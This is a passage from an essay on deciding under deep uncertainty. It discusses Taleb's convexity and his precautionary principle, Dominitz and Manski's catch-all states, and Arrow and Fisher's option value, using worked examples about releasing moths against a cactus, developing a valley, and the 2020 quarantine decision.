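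Derbyshire thinks attention to the worst case might have led the British government to impose a quarantine immediately. But a strict quarantine also has a frightening worst case, in lost output and closed businesses. Derbyshire suggests considering the criteria in order of priority, and the result then depends heavily on how they are ranked.

### Small losses and large gains

Taleb wants people to avoid any chance of ruin, but he is enthusiastic about trial and error when the losses are small. In *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (2012), he argues that tinkering works when people lose little from a bad result and gain a lot from a good one, an asymmetry he calls "convexity". He says luck and persistence don't explain why tinkering works, since errors also make planes crash and buildings collapse.

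His example is a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the change only if it improves the dish. Suppose a new spice is equally likely to make the dish one point better or one point worse. A cook who had to keep every result would gain nothing on average, while one who can throw away the failures gains half a point per trial. If the spices are more unpredictable, and make the dish three points better or worse, the average gain rises to one and a half points. People who can discard their failures therefore benefit from uncertainty, as long as the trials use few resources.

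In a talk at Stanford, *Trial With Small Error* (2013), Taleb described a computer simulation of two people. The first is intelligent and knows where he is going, but his payoffs have no convexity. The second has no idea where he is going, but loses little when he fails and occasionally wins a great deal. Taleb reported that the second did far better, and concluded that convexity matters much more than knowledge.

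He didn't say in the talk how much the intelligent person knew or how large the gains were, and the result depends on both. Suppose someone who knows nothing is equally likely to gain or lose 10 points on a trial, and someone who can discard failures loses only 1 point on each failure.

| Who runs the trial | Average gain per trial |
|---|---|
| Knows nothing, discards failures | 4.5 |
| Right 60% of the time, keeps every result | 2 |
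| Right 80% of the time, keeps every result | 6 |
| Right 80% of the time, discards failures | 7.8 |

The ignorant person in Taleb's simulation does better than the knowledgeable one only if the knowledgeable one is right less than 72.5% of the time. Someone who has knowledge and can also drop failures does best. The simulation therefore supports Taleb's claim that payoffs matter, but not a general preference for ignorance, because Taleb gave the knowledgeable person no way to drop a failure.

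Taleb also recommends dividing a research budget among as many trials as possible, because one success in a thousand may bring half of the total gain. Critics have compared this to buying lottery tickets, which also have small losses and a large prize but lose money on average. Taleb replies that lotteries have a known top prize, whereas nobody knows the upper limit for research. That is a real difference, but the unknown limit could still be too low to pay for the trials.

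### Capping a loss that nobody has listed

Taleb says that the error "has to be small", but it is unclear how anyone can know before the trial that it will be small when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski examine what a person must assume to act in this position. They give every possible state of the world, including a catch-all state for whatever is missing, a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list. Like degrees of surprise, the weights don't have to add up to 1. The person must then set limits on how much better or worse one action could be than another in the catch-all state.

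The conservationist can keep her weights of 0.7 for success and 0.3 for the moths dying out, and give 0.1 to "something else". On the listed outcomes, releasing the moths scores 24 points more than pulling up plants. Since "something else" has a weight of 0.1, a surprise would have to make the release 240 points worse than pulling up plants to cancel that lead. If she is sure that no surprise could be worse than that, she should release the moths. If she thinks every surprise would be at least that bad, she should keep pulling up plants. The method doesn't rank the two actions if she can say only that a surprise would make the release between 50 and 500 points worse, or if she can't set any limit on the difference.

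Taleb's cap is a limit of this kind, and how well it protects the conservationist depends on how she sets it. If she adds up the harms on her list, the cap doesn't protect her against harms missing from the list. It can protect her against those too if she builds it into the trial itself. A trader who buys an option can lose only the price of the option, whatever happens to the market. Similarly, keeping moths in a sealed glasshouse prevents them from eating a forest, even if nobody has thought of that harm.

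Even a cap of this sort may limit only some of the losses, or protect only some of the people affected. In one of Derbyshire's examples, an entrepreneur considers investing $5,000 but focuses on a possible loss of $10,000. She might still owe rent or compensation after losing the investment. A limited company protects its owners by leaving its lenders with the unpaid debts. A farmer who sprayed DDT risked little more than the price of the insecticide, but that price did not include the harm to birds.

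Caps on losses can also fail, which makes it hard to follow both Taleb's advice to run as many trials as possible and his warning about ruin. If each glasshouse has a 1% chance of letting moths escape, a conservationist who runs a hundred has about a 63% chance of at least one escape. If a single escape could do irreversible harm, she should run fewer trials and spend the money on better seals.

### When a full trial is too dangerous

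People who can't risk the full trial can sometimes make part of it reversible. The conservationist could release only male moths, which can't start a population, to learn whether they survive the winter, but she would learn nothing about what the caterpillars eat. A smaller trial can also miss dangers that appear only at full scale. Taleb and his co-authors make this point about systems whose parts affect one another, arguing that controlled experiments can't reveal every consequence in them.

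Models and rehearsals involve no physical danger, but they contain only what somebody has put into them. According to Derbyshire, the models that the British government used in early 2020 underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. If cases double every three days instead of every five, they increase about 25-fold in two weeks instead of sevenfold. But modelling is hard to avoid. The figure of 23,000 lives must come from a model of some kind, since nobody could run the first wave again.

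A person can also wait. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping an option open can have a value that ordinary calculations leave out. Their example was the irreversible development of wild land.

Suppose a government must decide whether to develop a valley, and cares about two periods. A developed valley is worth $10 million in each period. A wild valley is worth $6 million in the first period and either $20 million or $2 million in the second, with equal chances, depending on whether one of its plants turns out to yield a medicine.

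| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Keep it wild in both periods | $6 million | $11 million | $17 million |
| Keep it wild, learn about the plant, then decide | $6 million | $15 million | $21 million |

A government that compares only the first two plans will develop the valley. But if it can learn before the second period whether the plant is valuable, waiting is the best plan, because it can then keep the valley wild if the plant is valuable and develop it if not, for an average of $15 million in the second period.

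*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure the value of waiting. Quasi-option value, a term that grew out of Arrow and Fisher's work, is the value that learning adds if the government preserves the valley. Here it is $4 million ($21 million less $17 million). The option value that investment theorists use is the net advantage of waiting, here $1 million ($21 million less $20 million).

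The OECD notes that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to gather new information. If the government would learn nothing about the plant by waiting, it would do better to develop the valley now. Similarly, a conservationist who postpones the release but doesn't study the moths gains nothing from the delay.

Waiting can also remove options. If the British government had imposed a quarantine in early 2020 and the virus had proved mild, it could have ended the quarantine after a week, though it couldn't have recovered the lost output. It could not undo the infections from two weeks of waiting. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore favours the step that leaves more choices open later, which may be the more drastic one.

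### Precaution and the costs of refusing

Governments often appeal to a precautionary principle when they can't test something safely. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, they agreed not to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. Taleb and his co-authors propose a stricter principle for fewer cases. If an action might cause irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, they would forbid it until its supporters show with near-certainty that it is safe. They would apply this to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, whose possible harm they consider more limited and better understood.

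They reason that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. A writer for The NESS (2014), a sceptics' society, found the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute, and thought its account of genetically modified crops biologically naive.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss gives no guidance when refusing an action might also lead to ruin. Suppose a new crop has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world's farmland, while farmers without it face a one-in-a-million chance that a plant disease does the same. The expected loss is infinite either way, so the calculation doesn't favour either choice, although the disease is a thousand times more likely to destroy the farmland. Someone who used a very large finite loss instead would still avoid most gambles with ruin, and could also compare these two.

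The psychologist Jonathan Baron makes a broader objection to precaution, which the statistician Andrew Gelman mentions on his blog (2015). Baron regards the precautionary principle as an example of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from failing to act, because the principle ignores the benefits people give up. Taleb replies that benefits are limited but the harm from ruin is not. This reply works only if refusing to act cannot itself lead to ruin.

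Dominitz and Manski argue that a case for precaution requires surprises to be worse for one action than for the other, by enough to outweigh the riskier action's advantage on the listed outcomes. In their example of climate policy, cutting emissions aggressively may be the safe option and cutting them gradually the one open to nasty surprises, in which case precaution requires people to do more.

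The conservationist has some reason to expect worse surprises from moths than from pulling up plants, because people have pulled up plants for a long time and would probably have noticed a catastrophe. But she has no such record of what happens to the land if the cactus keeps spreading for another fifty years, and if pulling fails to stop it, she may not be able to undo the spread either.
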